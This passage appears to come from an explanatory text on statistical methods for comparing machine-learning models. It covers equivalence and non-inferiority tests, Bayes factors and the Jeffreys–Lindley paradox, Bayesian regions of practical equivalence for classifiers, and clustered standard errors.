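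A significant result from a test with a margin is more useful than one from an ordinary test because it supports a minimum size for the lead, but the test needs more data. If the true lead is 3.9 points, a one-sided test for any lead at all reaches 80% power with about 1,400 items. A test for a lead of at least 1 point needs about 2,600 for the same power.

The margin can also lie on the other side of zero. If a new medical treatment is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one, its developers may only need to show that it is not worse by more than a small amount. This is called a non-inferiority test. Such a test suits the GNN because it is much smaller than the language model. With a margin of 1 point, p is 0.005. The data are therefore strong evidence that this GNN is not much worse than the language model on German–English, but only weak evidence that it is much better.

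### Showing that two models are close

A large p-value does not support the claim that a new method is "on par" with an old one, though machine-learning papers often make that claim because a test found no significant difference. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is instead that the models differ by at least some margin, so the researcher needs data to show that the difference is smaller than that.

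Drug regulation is where the method comes from. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, trace it to the approval of generic drugs, where a manufacturer has to show that the body absorbs the copy about as well as the original. The standard procedure, which Schuirmann published in 1987, is called two one-sided tests. For German–English with a margin of 5 points, it works as follows:

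1. Test whether the GNN is less than 5 points worse. The gap is (3.9 + 5)/1.885 = 4.72 standard errors from that edge, and p is about 10⁻⁶.
2. Test whether the GNN is less than 5 points better. The gap is only 0.58 standard errors inside that edge, and p is 0.28.
3. Take the larger p-value, 0.28, as the result.

The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the researcher claims equivalence only if both reject. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017), a paper on clinical trials, points out that the true gap cannot be beyond both edges of the equivalence range at once, so at most one of the two nulls is true. A false claim of equivalence requires rejecting the true null, which happens at most 5% of the time.

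The procedure rejects at the 0.05 level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail. For German–English, the interval runs from 0.8 to 7.0 points, so it extends beyond the region from −5 to 5 but lies inside the region from −8 to 8.

The two models differ significantly (p = 0.04) and are also significantly equivalent within 8 points (p = 0.015). These results don't conflict, because the true gap is probably above zero and probably below 8. But a margin of 8 points may be too wide to count as equivalence. The human participants in Sterner and Teufel's study beat the language model by only 4.6 points, so this margin would treat them as equivalent too.

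Showing that two models perform almost equally takes a lot of data. The 90% interval is 6.2 points wide, but a range of 3 points either way is only 6 points wide, so no result on 1,000 items with this much disagreement could show that the models are within 3 points of each other. A researcher would need about 30,600 items to have an 80% chance of showing that two exactly equal models are within 1 point.

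Knopov and Shvai found the same problem with training runs. Knopov had earlier compared two ways of training an image model to recognise unfamiliar images, using AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one. The two methods' AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not show that they were equivalent (p = 0.33). Knopov had trained each method only twice. When Knopov and Shvai simulated the experiment with the variation seen in those runs, the test showed equivalence only about 3% of the time with two runs per method. Even if the methods were exactly equal, 80% power would require twelve runs per method.

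A larger test set would help only up to a point, because it reduces the noise from the choice of items but not the variation between training runs. The p-values in the table above leave out this variation, because they come from one trained GNN.

### Choosing the alternative after seeing the data

A researcher with six p-values could report only the alternative with the most favorable result. The error rates hold only if the researcher chose the alternative and the margin before seeing the results.

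Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the results doubles the false positive rate. If the models are equally good, z is above 1.645 in 5% of experiments and below −1.645 in another 5%. A researcher who first looks at which model is ahead, and then runs a one-sided test in its favour, will reject the null in both cases, for a total of 10%. On German–English, the p-value is 0.02 if the alternative hypothesis is that the GNN is better, and 0.98 if it is that the language model is better. A researcher who has seen the results may be tempted to say they expected the GNN to win, but beforehand they might well have picked the far larger language model.

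A researcher can use the two-sided test to name the better model without predicting in advance which one it will be. At the 0.05 level, the test is equivalent to two one-sided tests at 0.025 each, so the chance of naming a winner when the models are equal stays at 5%.

Margins are even easier to adjust. Lowering the superiority margin from 1 point to 0.5 reduces the p-value from 0.06 to 0.04. For equivalence, a wide enough margin always gives a significant result. Even on the small Chinese–English test set, the two models are significantly equivalent with a margin of 9 points (p = 0.045). A finding of equivalence is therefore uninformative if the researcher picks the margin after seeing the data.

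The confidence interval doesn't have this problem. "The gap is probably below 7 points" is a fair reading of the German–English data no matter when someone makes it, and readers can compare the 7 with whatever margin matters to them. Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the 90% interval together with the margin, so that readers can see how the decision depends on the margin. The margin has to come from outside the data, such as from the cost of switching models or the harm done by a wrong answer.

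### The counternull

The observed gap of 3.9 points is 2.07 standard errors above zero and 2.07 standard errors below 7.8. If the researcher took "the GNN is 7.8 points better" as the null hypothesis, the p-value would again be 0.04. A true gap of 7.8 points therefore fits the data exactly as well as no gap.

*The Counternull Value of an Effect Size*, published in *Psychological Science*, introduced this second value and named it the counternull. When the estimate varies symmetrically around the true gap, as it nearly does here, the counternull is twice the observed effect. The paper presents it as a guard against treating a non-significant result as an estimate of zero and against treating a significant result as an important one.

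The counternull is most useful against the mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. On Indonesian–English, the language model led by 3.5 points with p = 0.077, which many papers would report as "no difference". The counternull there is a 7-point lead, and a reader who accepts zero as compatible with the data must also accept 7 points. Bind and Rubin (2025), in *Counternull Sets in Randomized Experiments*, think that researchers too often conclude from non-significant results that a treatment has no effect, and that requiring them to report counternull values could help.

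The counternull is less useful when the p-value is very small. In the first section's example of a 1-point gap on 100,000 items, the counternull is 2 points, and p is about 10⁻²³ whether the hypothesized gap is zero or 2 points. Both values fit the data extremely poorly, so the confidence interval is more informative.

### Bayes factors

In all of these tests, the alternative only determines where the null ends and which results count as extreme. A p-value does not depend on how well the alternative predicts the data, but a Bayes factor does. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other, so a value of 3 means that the first hypothesis predicts the data three times as well as the second.

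The hypothesis "the models differ" doesn't predict specific results because it doesn't specify the size of the difference. The researcher has to add a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible gaps if the null is false. A simple choice is a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation, τ, that sets the typical size of the gap. With τ = 5 points, there is about a two-thirds probability that the gap is less than 5 points in either direction.

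Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, gives the formula for this case. Write k for τ² divided by the squared standard error. The Bayes factor for the null against the alternative is then

BF₀₁ = √(1 + k) × exp(−(z²/2) × k/(1 + k))

Values above 1 favour the null, and values below 1 favour a difference. For German–English with τ = 5 points:

1. k = 5²/1.885² = 7.04.
2. √(1 + k) = √8.04 = 2.84.
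3. z²/2 = 2.07²/2 = 2.14, and 2.14 × 7.04/8.04 = 1.87. The exponential of −1.87 is 0.154.
4. BF₀₁ = 2.84 × 0.154 = 0.44, which is 2.3 to 1 in favour of a difference.

With τ = 50 points, k is 704, the square root is about 26.6 and the exponential is 0.118. BF₀₁ is then 3.1, so the same data favour the null by about 3 to 1.

| Typical gap under the alternative (τ), in points | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
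| 1 | 1.4 to 1 for a difference |
| 3.4 | 2.5 to 1 for a difference |
| 5 | 2.3 to 1 for a difference |
| 15 | about even |
| 50 | 3.1 to 1 for the null |

The Bayes factor of 2.3 in the second row is the largest that this kind of alternative can give for this result. Harold Jeffreys, the British geophysicist and statistician who developed Bayes factors in the 1930s, described values below 3 as "hardly worth mentioning". If the null and the alternative with τ = 5 start out equally probable, a Bayes factor of 2.3 leaves the null with a probability of about 30%, even though p is 0.04.

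If the alternative hypothesis is that the GNN is better, typically by 5 points, the Bayes factor rises from 2.3 to more than 4, for much the same reason that the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one. The warning against choosing a side after seeing the results also applies.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

A large test set can turn a significant result into evidence for the null, just as a wide prior can. The formula uses the prior width and the standard error only as a ratio, so a test set 100 times larger, which makes the standard error ten times smaller, has the same effect as a prior ten times wider. The next table keeps τ at 5 points, the disagreement rate at 35.7% and the p-value at 0.04. The number of items varies, and the gap changes with it to keep the p-value fixed.

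| Items | Gap that gives p = 0.04, in points | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 to 1 for a difference |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | about even |
| 100,000 | 0.39 | 3.1 to 1 for the null |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 10 to 1 for the null |

A researcher using the 0.05 level would reject the null in every row, while one using the Bayes factor would keep it in the last two. This conflict is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957 with an example in which a result is significant at the 5% level while the null has a probability of 95%. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021) show in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that Jeffreys had been making the point since 1935, in sixteen articles and two books.

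Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, explains the mechanism with an approximation that holds when the prior is much wider than the standard error:

BF₀₁ ≈ (τ / standard error) × exp(−z²/2)

Like the p-value, the exponential depends only on z. The ratio in front penalizes vague alternatives. An alternative with typical gaps of 5 points spreads its probability widely, so it puts very little near 0.12 points, the gap measured on a million items. The null puts all of its probability at zero, only about two standard errors away. Neither predicts the measured gap well, but the null predicts it better. Wagenmakers and Ly quote Jeffreys's rule for such cases, which was to "adopt the less remarkable coincidence".

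An example that Wagenmakers and Ly adapt from the statistician Jack Good makes the same point without a prior on the size of the effect. A bag holds ten balls, some white and some black, and the null is that five are white. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. Drawing 120 white out of 200 gives p ≈ 0.006, and so does 9,690 out of 19,000. In the larger sample, 51% of the draws are white. The closest alternative is six white balls, which should give about 60%. The larger sample therefore strongly supports the null, although its p-value is small enough to reject it.

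### Objections to the priors, and replies

Much of the argument over the paradox is about whether the alternative hypothesis was sensible. Maurice Bartlett pointed out in 1957 that Lindley had left the width of the prior out of the formula. Widening the prior can push the Bayes factor as far towards the null as anyone likes. A prior spread evenly over all values from minus infinity to infinity gives infinite support for the null whatever the data, which Bartlett called a "silly answer". *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) likewise treats the paradox partly as a warning against using such priors in testing.

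For German–English, the objection is right about τ = 50. Random guessing scores 50% on this task, so a 50-point gap would normally mean that one model is perfect and the other is guessing. But the prior puts about a third of its probability on gaps larger than that. The 3-to-1 result for the null therefore comes from comparing "no difference" with an implausible alternative.

Wagenmakers and Ly object to using this argument after the fact, because whenever the estimated effect is close to zero, someone can say that the prior was too wide. If that were always a good reason to narrow it, no data could support the null. Their objection applies to a researcher who narrows the prior until the answer changes, but not to one who rules out a 50-point difference before looking at the data.

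Bartlett also suggested narrowing the prior as the sample grows, reasoning that people collect large samples when they expect small effects. Wagenmakers and Ly reply that people collect large samples for many other reasons, such as having the money or an easy source of data. This is true in machine learning, where test sets are often as large as the available data allow. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) derives a prior that removes the paradox by making the Bayes factor independent of the sample size. Under this prior, however, a gap of zero on a million items supports the null no more than a gap of zero on a thousand.

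Other critics object to the null hypothesis itself, because an effect is hardly ever exactly zero. This objection applies well to machine learning, as two different models almost never have exactly the same accuracy. Wagenmakers and Ly answer that the paradox survives if the null is a narrow range of small gaps. Suppose typical gaps are 1 point under the null and 5 points under the alternative. The German–English data then favour the alternative by 1.6 to 1. If the p-value stays at 0.04 while the test set grows, the evidence eventually favours the null, but never by more than 5 to 1, the ratio of the two widths. The conflict with the p-value remains, but it is much milder than with a null of exactly zero.

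Lovric's criticism applies to Bayes factors in general. Every result that is significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test has a flip point, a prior width at which the Bayes factor switches from favoring an effect to favoring the null. For German–English, that width is about 15 points. In one of Lovric's examples, with 5,000 observations and p = 0.05, the Bayes factor goes from 1.6:1 in favor of an effect to 21:1 in favor of the null as the prior widens. Lovric argues that two researchers with the same data will always compute the same two-sided p-value but may disagree about which hypothesis a Bayes factor supports.

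Wagenmakers defends this sensitivity with a small example in the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*. Ten pairs of patients try a real and a sham treatment, and the real one does better in five pairs. Analysed together, the results favour "no difference" by 2.71 to 1. If the five successes arrive first, they favour a difference by 5.33 to 1 and shift the prior heavily towards success. The five failures that follow contradict this new prior so badly that they favour the null by 14.44 to 1. Since 14.44/5.33 is 2.71, the order of the data makes no difference. A method that ignored the updated prior would count both batches as evidence against the null, even though the combined results are evenly split.

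This shows that a Bayes factor has to depend on the prior, but it doesn't help a researcher choose a prior. Lovric is right that the choice can determine the conclusion, so the researcher has to justify it and show how much it affects the result. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) advises reporting results for a plausible range of priors, and *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) treats the Bayes factor as a function of the prior's width instead of a single number.

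The other ten language pairs give a rough idea of how large the gap between the two models could plausibly be on German–English. The typical gap on those pairs (the root mean square) is about 5 points, or about 2 points without Turkish–German, where the language model was far ahead. For every prior width from 2 to 5 points, the Bayes factor favours a difference by between 2.1 and 2.5 to 1.

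## Two classifiers on 54 data sets: significant differences that are too small to matter

The previous section applied margins to a single test set. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017) applied a margin of 1 point to 540 comparisons of classifiers and counted how often the conclusion differed from that of an ordinary significance test. They concluded that machine-learning researchers should stop using significance tests.

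Their main example compares two classifiers, naive Bayes and AODE (averaged one-dependence estimators), on 54 public data sets. Naive Bayes is a simple method that assumes the features of a case are unrelated once the category is known. AODE refines it by letting the features depend on one other feature at a time and averaging the resulting models.

### A hundred results that are not independent

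Benavoli and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times on each data set, with a different random split each time. Each run holds out every fold once, so the ten runs give 100 differences in accuracy between the two classifiers.

An ordinary paired t-test treats these 100 results as independent, but any two training sets in the same run share eight of their nine folds, and every run reuses the same cases. A few unusual cases that mislead one classifier can therefore affect most of the results. Averaging correlated results removes less noise than averaging independent ones, so the test underestimates the standard error and rejects a true null hypothesis far more than 5% of the time.

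Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proved in 2003 that there is no unbiased way to estimate the correlation from the results themselves. They proposed a rule of thumb, which sets it equal to the share of the data in the test fold, here one tenth. The corrected t-test that follows from this is

t = m / (s × √(1/N + n_test/n_train))

where m is the mean of the N differences, s is their standard deviation, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of cases in the test and training sets. The ordinary test has only 1/N under the square root. With ten folds the extra term is 1/9, which is eleven times as large as 1/N when N is 100. In effect, the 100 results count as about eight independent ones, and no number of extra runs can raise that above nine.

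On the "anneal" data set, AODE was 1.94 points more accurate on average, with s = 1.58 points. The ordinary test would give a t of about 12 and a p-value of about 10⁻²¹. The corrected test gives t = 3.52 and p = 0.00065. The correction is only an approximation, since Nadeau and Bengio derived it for random splits and not for non-overlapping folds, but it is much closer to the truth than no correction.

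The corrected test rejected equality on 19 of the 54 data sets at the 0.05 level. AODE was ahead on all 19.

### The "hepatitis" example

On one of the 19, labelled "hepatitis", AODE led by 0.21 points on average. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the 100 results and 0.048 with all 100, although every observed difference was smaller than 1 point. Benavoli and colleagues take this as showing that adding data leads to rejecting the null hypothesis even when the difference is trivial.

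The example shows that a significant difference can be tiny, but it is weak evidence about adding data, because the other 85 results come from retraining and retesting on the same cases. By the corrected formula, the 15 results count as about 5.6 independent ones and the 100 as about 8.3, so the researcher gained little information. If the average and the spread stayed the same, a thousand runs instead of ten would lower p only from 0.048 to about 0.037. Without the correction, p would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ after ten runs, and more runs could push it arbitrarily close to zero.

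New cases would have a different effect, because larger folds make each accuracy figure vary less, which reduces s. So the general claim is correct, but this example doesn't demonstrate it.

### The region of practical equivalence

Benavoli and colleagues propose a Bayesian analysis instead. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the true mean difference and updates it with the results to get a posterior distribution, which gives the probability that the true difference lies in any given range. Unlike a Bayes factor for "no difference", this analysis gives no special weight to a difference of exactly zero.

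The analyst also chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For classification accuracy, Benavoli and colleagues use −1 to 1 percentage point. The posterior gives three probabilities: that the first classifier is better by more than 1 point, that the two are within 1 point of each other, and that the second is better by more than 1 point. The analyst accepts a conclusion if its probability is above 0.95 and otherwise leaves the comparison undecided.

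The 0.95 threshold can come from a judgement about how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict. If a wrong verdict is 20 times as bad, a verdict is worth giving only when the chance that it is wrong is below 1 in 20. A team that judged it 10 times as bad would use 0.90.

On the "squash-unstored" data set, AODE led naive Bayes by 5.6 points, but p was 0.30. The probability that AODE is better by more than 1 point is 79%, that the two are practically equivalent 9%, and that naive Bayes is better by more than 1 point 13%. Although the difference is not significant, the evidence clearly favours AODE, but it is not conclusive.

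The next table applies the same method to six other data sets, using the published mean differences and p-values.

| Data set label | AODE's lead, in points | p-value | AODE better by over 1 point | Within 1 point | Naive Bayes better by over 1 point | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anneal | 1.94 | 0.00065 | 95% | 5% | under 1% | AODE better |
| solar-flare-C | 2.78 | 0.035 | 91% | 9% | under 1% | undecided |
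| splice | 0.70 | 0.004 | 10% | 90% | under 1% | undecided |
| hepatitis | 0.21 | 0.048 | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% | equivalent |
| audiology | 0.26 | 0.62 | 8% | 91% | 1% | undecided |
| breast-cancer | −0.47 | 0.60 | 5% | 68% | 27% | undecided |

AODE's lead is probably too small to matter on "splice" and probably large enough to matter on "solar-flare-C", even though "splice" has a much smaller p-value. The last two rows have almost the same p-value, but we can tell much more from the data about how close the classifiers are on "audiology" than on "breast-cancer".

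Benavoli and colleagues also compare the data sets labelled "ecoli" and "iris", which both have p-values of about 0.001 or less. The individual differences between the classifiers range over about 35 points on "ecoli" and 7 on "iris". They say that the uncertainty on "ecoli" includes zero, but they are confusing the spread of single results with uncertainty about the average. Their own posterior for "ecoli" lies entirely on AODE's side of zero.

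Under the Bayesian rule, 14 of the 19 significant results for naive Bayes and AODE were practical differences, one ("hepatitis") was an equivalence and four were undecided. A Bonferroni correction for 54 tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0009, would also have removed those last five. It would have kept 12 or 13 of the 14 practical differences, since one p-value is printed as 0.001, which is too coarsely rounded to tell. Some of what the region filters out is therefore weak evidence. The two methods disagree when the evidence is strong and the difference is small. If "splice" had several times as many cases and the lead stayed at 0.7 points, the difference would easily remain significant after the correction, but the classifiers would be equivalent under the Bayesian rule.

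### All 540 comparisons

Benavoli and colleagues then added three more classifiers: hidden naive Bayes (another refinement of naive Bayes), the decision-tree learner J48, and a version of J48 with "grafting", which adds branches to a finished tree. The five classifiers form ten pairs, which gives 540 comparisons across the 54 data sets.

| Corrected t-test | Comparisons | Different by more than 1 point | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
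|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |
| Total | 540 | 142 | 80 | 318 |

About 71% of the 199 significant differences were also practical differences. In the other 57 cases, a reader who took "significant" to mean "more than 1 point" would have lacked good support for that conclusion. Only 3% of the significant differences were almost certainly below 1 point.

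Among the non-significant comparisons, where the t-test supports no conclusion, 74 (22%) count as equivalent under the Bayesian rule. But 40 of the 74 come from J48 and its grafted version, which are nearly the same program. The other nine pairs account for 34 equivalences in 291 comparisons, or about 12%. Benavoli and colleagues point out that their rule leads to more decisions than the t-test, 222 against 199. It still leaves 59% of the comparisons undecided, mostly because the data sets are too small to tell whether the classifiers differ by a percentage point.

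The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can compare two classifiers across all 54 data sets at once. It takes their average difference on each data set, ranks these differences by absolute size, and checks whether those in one direction rank systematically higher than those in the other. For J48 and its grafted version, the p-value was below 0.001, but the corresponding Bayesian test gave a probability of 1.000 that the two are practically equivalent. The differences lean in one direction consistently enough for the Wilcoxon test to detect, but they are too small to matter in practice.

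For naive Bayes against AODE, the signed-rank test gave p = 10⁻⁶, and its Bayesian version gave a 90% probability that AODE was better by more than 1 point. Benavoli and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model, which uses all 100 results from each of the 54 data sets and treats the true differences on them as draws from a common distribution. This lowered the probability to 72% according to their table, although they write "almost 100%" in the text. The 90% and 72% are the shares of posterior samples in which a lead of more than 1 point for AODE is the most probable of the three outcomes on a new data set.

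The two Bayesian methods differ more sharply on AODE and J48. The signed-rank method gives a 91% probability that AODE is better, while the hierarchical model puts that probability at 46% and the probability that the two are equivalent at 51%. Benavoli and colleagues trust the hierarchical model more because it accounts for the noise in each data set's results. Even so, a posterior probability depends on the model used to compute it, just as a p-value depends on the choice of test.

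### Is exact equality worth testing?

The counts support a broader argument about the null hypothesis that two classifiers are equally accurate. Two different classifiers almost never have exactly the same accuracy, so rejecting this hypothesis rules out something nobody believed before the experiment. The test will reject it if the sample is large enough, so Benavoli and colleagues argue that a significant result may show only that the researcher collected enough data.

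Psychologists have made this argument for decades. *Null regions*, a 2023 paper on statistical inference, cites Paul Meehl's warning that greater precision almost guarantees a significant result in support of any theory, however worthless. It adds that a stricter threshold, such as 0.005, would make the evidence stronger but would still test against an effect of exactly zero. In the comparison of naive Bayes and AODE, the difference on "hepatitis" is no longer significant at 0.005, but the 0.7-point difference on "splice" still is.

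A two-sided test, as in the previous section, can also show which classifier is better. This is informative here because AODE might have been ahead on some data sets and naive Bayes on others. AODE won all 19 significant comparisons, and naive Bayes was ahead on only eight of the 54 data sets, never significantly. But someone deciding whether to replace a working classifier also needs to know how much better the new one is.

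Critics of the Bayesian rule can also point out that the width of the region is a choice. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), a companion paper, says that analysts set the limits from experience and that no limits are uniquely correct. With a region of half a point either way, 16 rather than 14 of the 19 significant differences between naive Bayes and AODE would count as practical. A fixed region of 1 point also does not account for the error rate, which affects how much a point matters.

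The choice has a bigger effect when the score has no natural unit. Williams describes a standard default for such scores, which extends the region a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences on either side of zero. For the "hepatitis" results, that is only 0.03 points. The same data that showed the classifiers to be almost certainly equivalent would now give a probability just above 95% that AODE is practically better. With this default and ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation, a difference counts as practical whenever the two-sided p-value is below about 0.054, which includes all 19 significant results. The region is useful only if its width comes from knowledge of the application.

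A third reply concerns how much of the improvement comes from Bayesian statistics. Benavoli and colleagues use a matching prior, which is flat over all possible mean differences, so the posterior has exactly the same centre, shape and width as the curve behind the corrected t-test. For "anneal", the posterior probability that naive Bayes is the better classifier is about 0.0003, which is half of the two-sided p-value.

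The region adds nothing that a frequentist test cannot reproduce. A one-sided test of "AODE is better by at least 1 point" on "anneal" works like this:

1. Subtract the margin from the lead: 1.94 − 1 = 0.94 points.
2. Divide by the corrected standard error, 0.55 points, which gives t = 1.71.
3. Look up the one-sided p-value, which is 0.046.

The posterior probability of the same claim is 0.954, or 1 − 0.046. A significance test with a 1-point margin would therefore have given the same results for the 142 practical differences. Any two classifiers that are equivalent under the Bayesian rule would also be equivalent under a frequentist test with the same margin. The Bayesian rule is slightly stricter because it limits the total probability outside the region to 5%, whereas the equivalence test limits each side to 5%.

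Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge the numerical match but argue that the interpretation is what counts. A posterior of 0.954 is the probability that AODE is better by more than 1 point, which is what a researcher wants to know, while a p-value of 0.046 is the probability of data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. However, the posterior can be read this way only by someone who accepts the prior. A flat prior makes a lead of 40 points as plausible as a lead of 0.4, even though the two classifiers were within 2 points of each other on most of the 54 data sets. The hierarchical model meets this objection better because it estimates from the other data sets which differences are typical.

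The match also helps to explain why Bayesian and frequentist answers conflict only in some cases. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, notes that diffuse priors give results in line with significance tests. The claim that p-values exaggerate the evidence depends on a "spike", a lump of prior probability on exactly zero. Someone who believes that exact equality never holds has no reason to use a spike, and so cannot easily also argue that p-values exaggerate the evidence.

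### Should machine learning give up significance tests?

Machine-learning researchers took up significance testing in the late 1990s to make their comparisons more rigorous, while other fields were growing more doubtful about it. A 2022 post on a statistics blog, *the easygoing relationship between computer scientists and null hypothesis significance testing*, mocks the habit of treating significance tests as the fix for every weak comparison. Benavoli and colleagues consider the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, which banned the tests in 2015, an example to follow, and Williams agrees.

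In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (2006), Drummond objected to the effect of significance tests on research as much as to the statistics. He complained that reviewers accepted papers with marginal but significant improvements and rejected papers with new ideas for lack of testing. He wanted confidence intervals in place of tests so that readers could see how small many of the gains were, but he opposed making any new procedure compulsory and preferred to let researchers choose and justify their own.

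Some of Drummond's objections apply equally to the Bayesian alternative, because they concern flaws in the experiments that neither a p-value nor a posterior probability can correct. Researchers often tune their own method carefully and run the rival method with default settings, which biases the difference itself. The benchmark data sets are also not a random sample of real problems. He mentions the DNA data set Splice, in which half the examples are positive, whereas in real DNA the ratio is about 1 to 20. A hierarchical model that predicts the result on a new data set has to assume that the 54 data sets resemble the ones a user will meet.

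The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox gives another argument for abandoning the tests, especially in large studies. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of the items in a test set of 36,000. A p-value between 0.003 and 0.03 is then more than 20 times as probable if the models are equal as if one is truly 1 point better. But such a p-value also means the observed gap is less than half a point, so the data don't favour exact equality over a lead of 0.4 points. A confidence interval would show this without a Bayesian calculation.

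Defenders of p-values deny that the test answers the wrong question. In *The Practical Alternative to the p Value* (2021), the psychologist Daniël Lakens calls it the "statistician's fallacy" to tell researchers what they really want to know. This describes Benavoli and colleagues quite well, since they state that the questions researchers care about concern posterior probabilities. Lakens argues that in some situations the p-value does answer the researcher's question. One such situation is when a researcher only wants to rule out that a surprising lead is noise. *Multiple testing* (2026) reports that many statisticians think a ban on p-values goes too far, because a large estimated effect from a very small sample is highly dubious and the p-value helps to expose it. On "squash-unstored", a reader who saw only AODE's 5.6-point lead would be far too confident in it.

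Critics and defenders of significance tests disagree less about effect size than their rhetoric suggests. Lakens (2024), in *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05*, reviews 2019 proposals for replacing significance and finds that several amount to comparing the effect with the smallest meaningful one. One author wanted researchers to look for "oomph", a clearly noticeable improvement that needs no precise statistical criterion. Lakens replies that the improvement should be tested against a stated minimum. *d lakens responds to confidence interval crusading journal editors* (2022), on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, adds that critics usually attack only the test of exactly zero. Researchers who replace tests with confidence intervals still rely on the theory of testing, since a confidence interval consists of the values that a test would not reject.

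The 540 comparisons fit this view. They are good evidence against testing only for exact equality, because 57 of the 199 significant results did not establish a difference of more than 1 point. P-values calculated with the same margin would have led to the same conclusions, so the comparisons are not evidence against p-values in general.

Researchers still disagree about whether a method has to control how often it leads to false conclusions. Benavoli and colleagues see it as a strength that the posterior does not depend on when the researcher had planned to stop collecting data. They also think that false positives are hardly a concern if no null is ever exactly true, and that the region of practical equivalence reduces false alarms. Deborah Mayo and David Hand, by contrast, warn in *Statistical significance and its critics* (2022) that methods of this kind don't control error probabilities.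 Machete also considers it a disadvantage when results don't depend on the stopping point.

The objection matters in machine learning, because a team can easily retrain a model until the result looks good. Under the matching prior, the posterior probabilities come from the same curve as the p-values, so a team that stops at the first favourable figure will mislead itself in much the same way with either. The region makes such mistakes rarer, since chance has to produce a lead of more than 1 point, but does not eliminate them. The ASA's fourth principle, on reporting how many analyses researchers ran, therefore applies to posterior probabilities too. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for research on choosing and tuning algorithms, advises researchers to define their tests when they define the experiment, publish exact p-values and discuss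 the weight of the evidence separately.

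## Classifiers of mouse behaviour: a clear difference that disappeared after recalibration

A region of practical equivalence filters out differences too small to matter, but not differences that come from how a researcher scored the models. In an example from Williams, logistic regression beat a support vector machine with p = 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and the Bayesian rule gave a probability of 1.0 for a practical difference. After Williams rescaled the classifiers' outputs, the same rule was inconclusive.

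### The task and the score

The data come from *Of Mice and Mates* (Camilleri, Bains and Williams, 2023), a study of mice living in groups of three in their home cages. A camera films each cage from the side, and a program labels each mouse's behaviour, such as feeding or grooming, every second. Another mouse or a cardboard tunnel sometimes hides the animal, and labels for a hidden mouse would distort the statistics, so a separate classifier first decides whether each mouse is visible. Mice are hidden only about 7% of the time.

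Williams compares four classifiers for this first step. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, is the reference because Camilleri and colleagues chose it for their system. The others are naive Bayes, a small neural network and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest possible margin.

Each classifier's score for one second of video is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.1 scores −2.30, so confident mistakes lower the score the most. Logistic regression scored 0.34 higher than the SVM on average, so it typically gave the correct answer about 1.4 times as much probability. The paired t-test gave t = 7.06, and Cohen's d was 0.53, a medium effect. Logistic regression had no clear lead over the neural network (p = 0.38).

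### 20,343 seconds, 176 observations

The test set has 20,343 labelled seconds from 60 two-minute clips. With three mice per clip, and a few combinations missing, that makes 176 pairings of a clip and a mouse. A mouse that is behind the tunnel in one second is probably still there in the next, so Williams averaged the scores for each mouse in each clip and used N = 176.

As with the chat replies in the CARE study, treating related items as independent makes the usual standard error, s/√N, too small. If a researcher copied every test item ten times, the standard error would fall by a factor of about 3.2 and t would rise by the same factor, although nobody had learned anything new. Related items are a milder version of this. If a test set consists of groups of m items, and the results within a group have a correlation of r, the usual formula gives a standard error that is too small by a factor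 of

√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

Each clip has about 116 seconds, so even a correlation of 0.1 between seconds in the same clip would make the standard error 3.5 times too small if the test treated them as independent. If the seconds within a clip were nearly identical, a test on all 20,343 seconds would have given a t of about 76 instead of 7.

Tests of language models often have the same structure. A reading test may have many questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may contain one question in several languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which work as follows:

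1. Subtract the overall mean from each item's result.
2. Add up these deviations within each group, and square each group's total.
3. Add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of items.

If the items in a group are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the standard error is close to the usual one. If the items rise and fall together, their deviations add up to large totals, which make the standard error large too.

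Miller calculated both kinds for Anthropic models on three real tests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated tests with 250 groups of questions and three strengths of correlation. The last column of the table, a new calculation, gives the correct p-value when the usual formula gives 0.001 and the standard error is too small by the ratio shown.

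| Test | Questions per group | Clustered ÷ usual standard error | p = 0.001 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions on passages (Miller) | about 16 | 3.05 | 0.28 |
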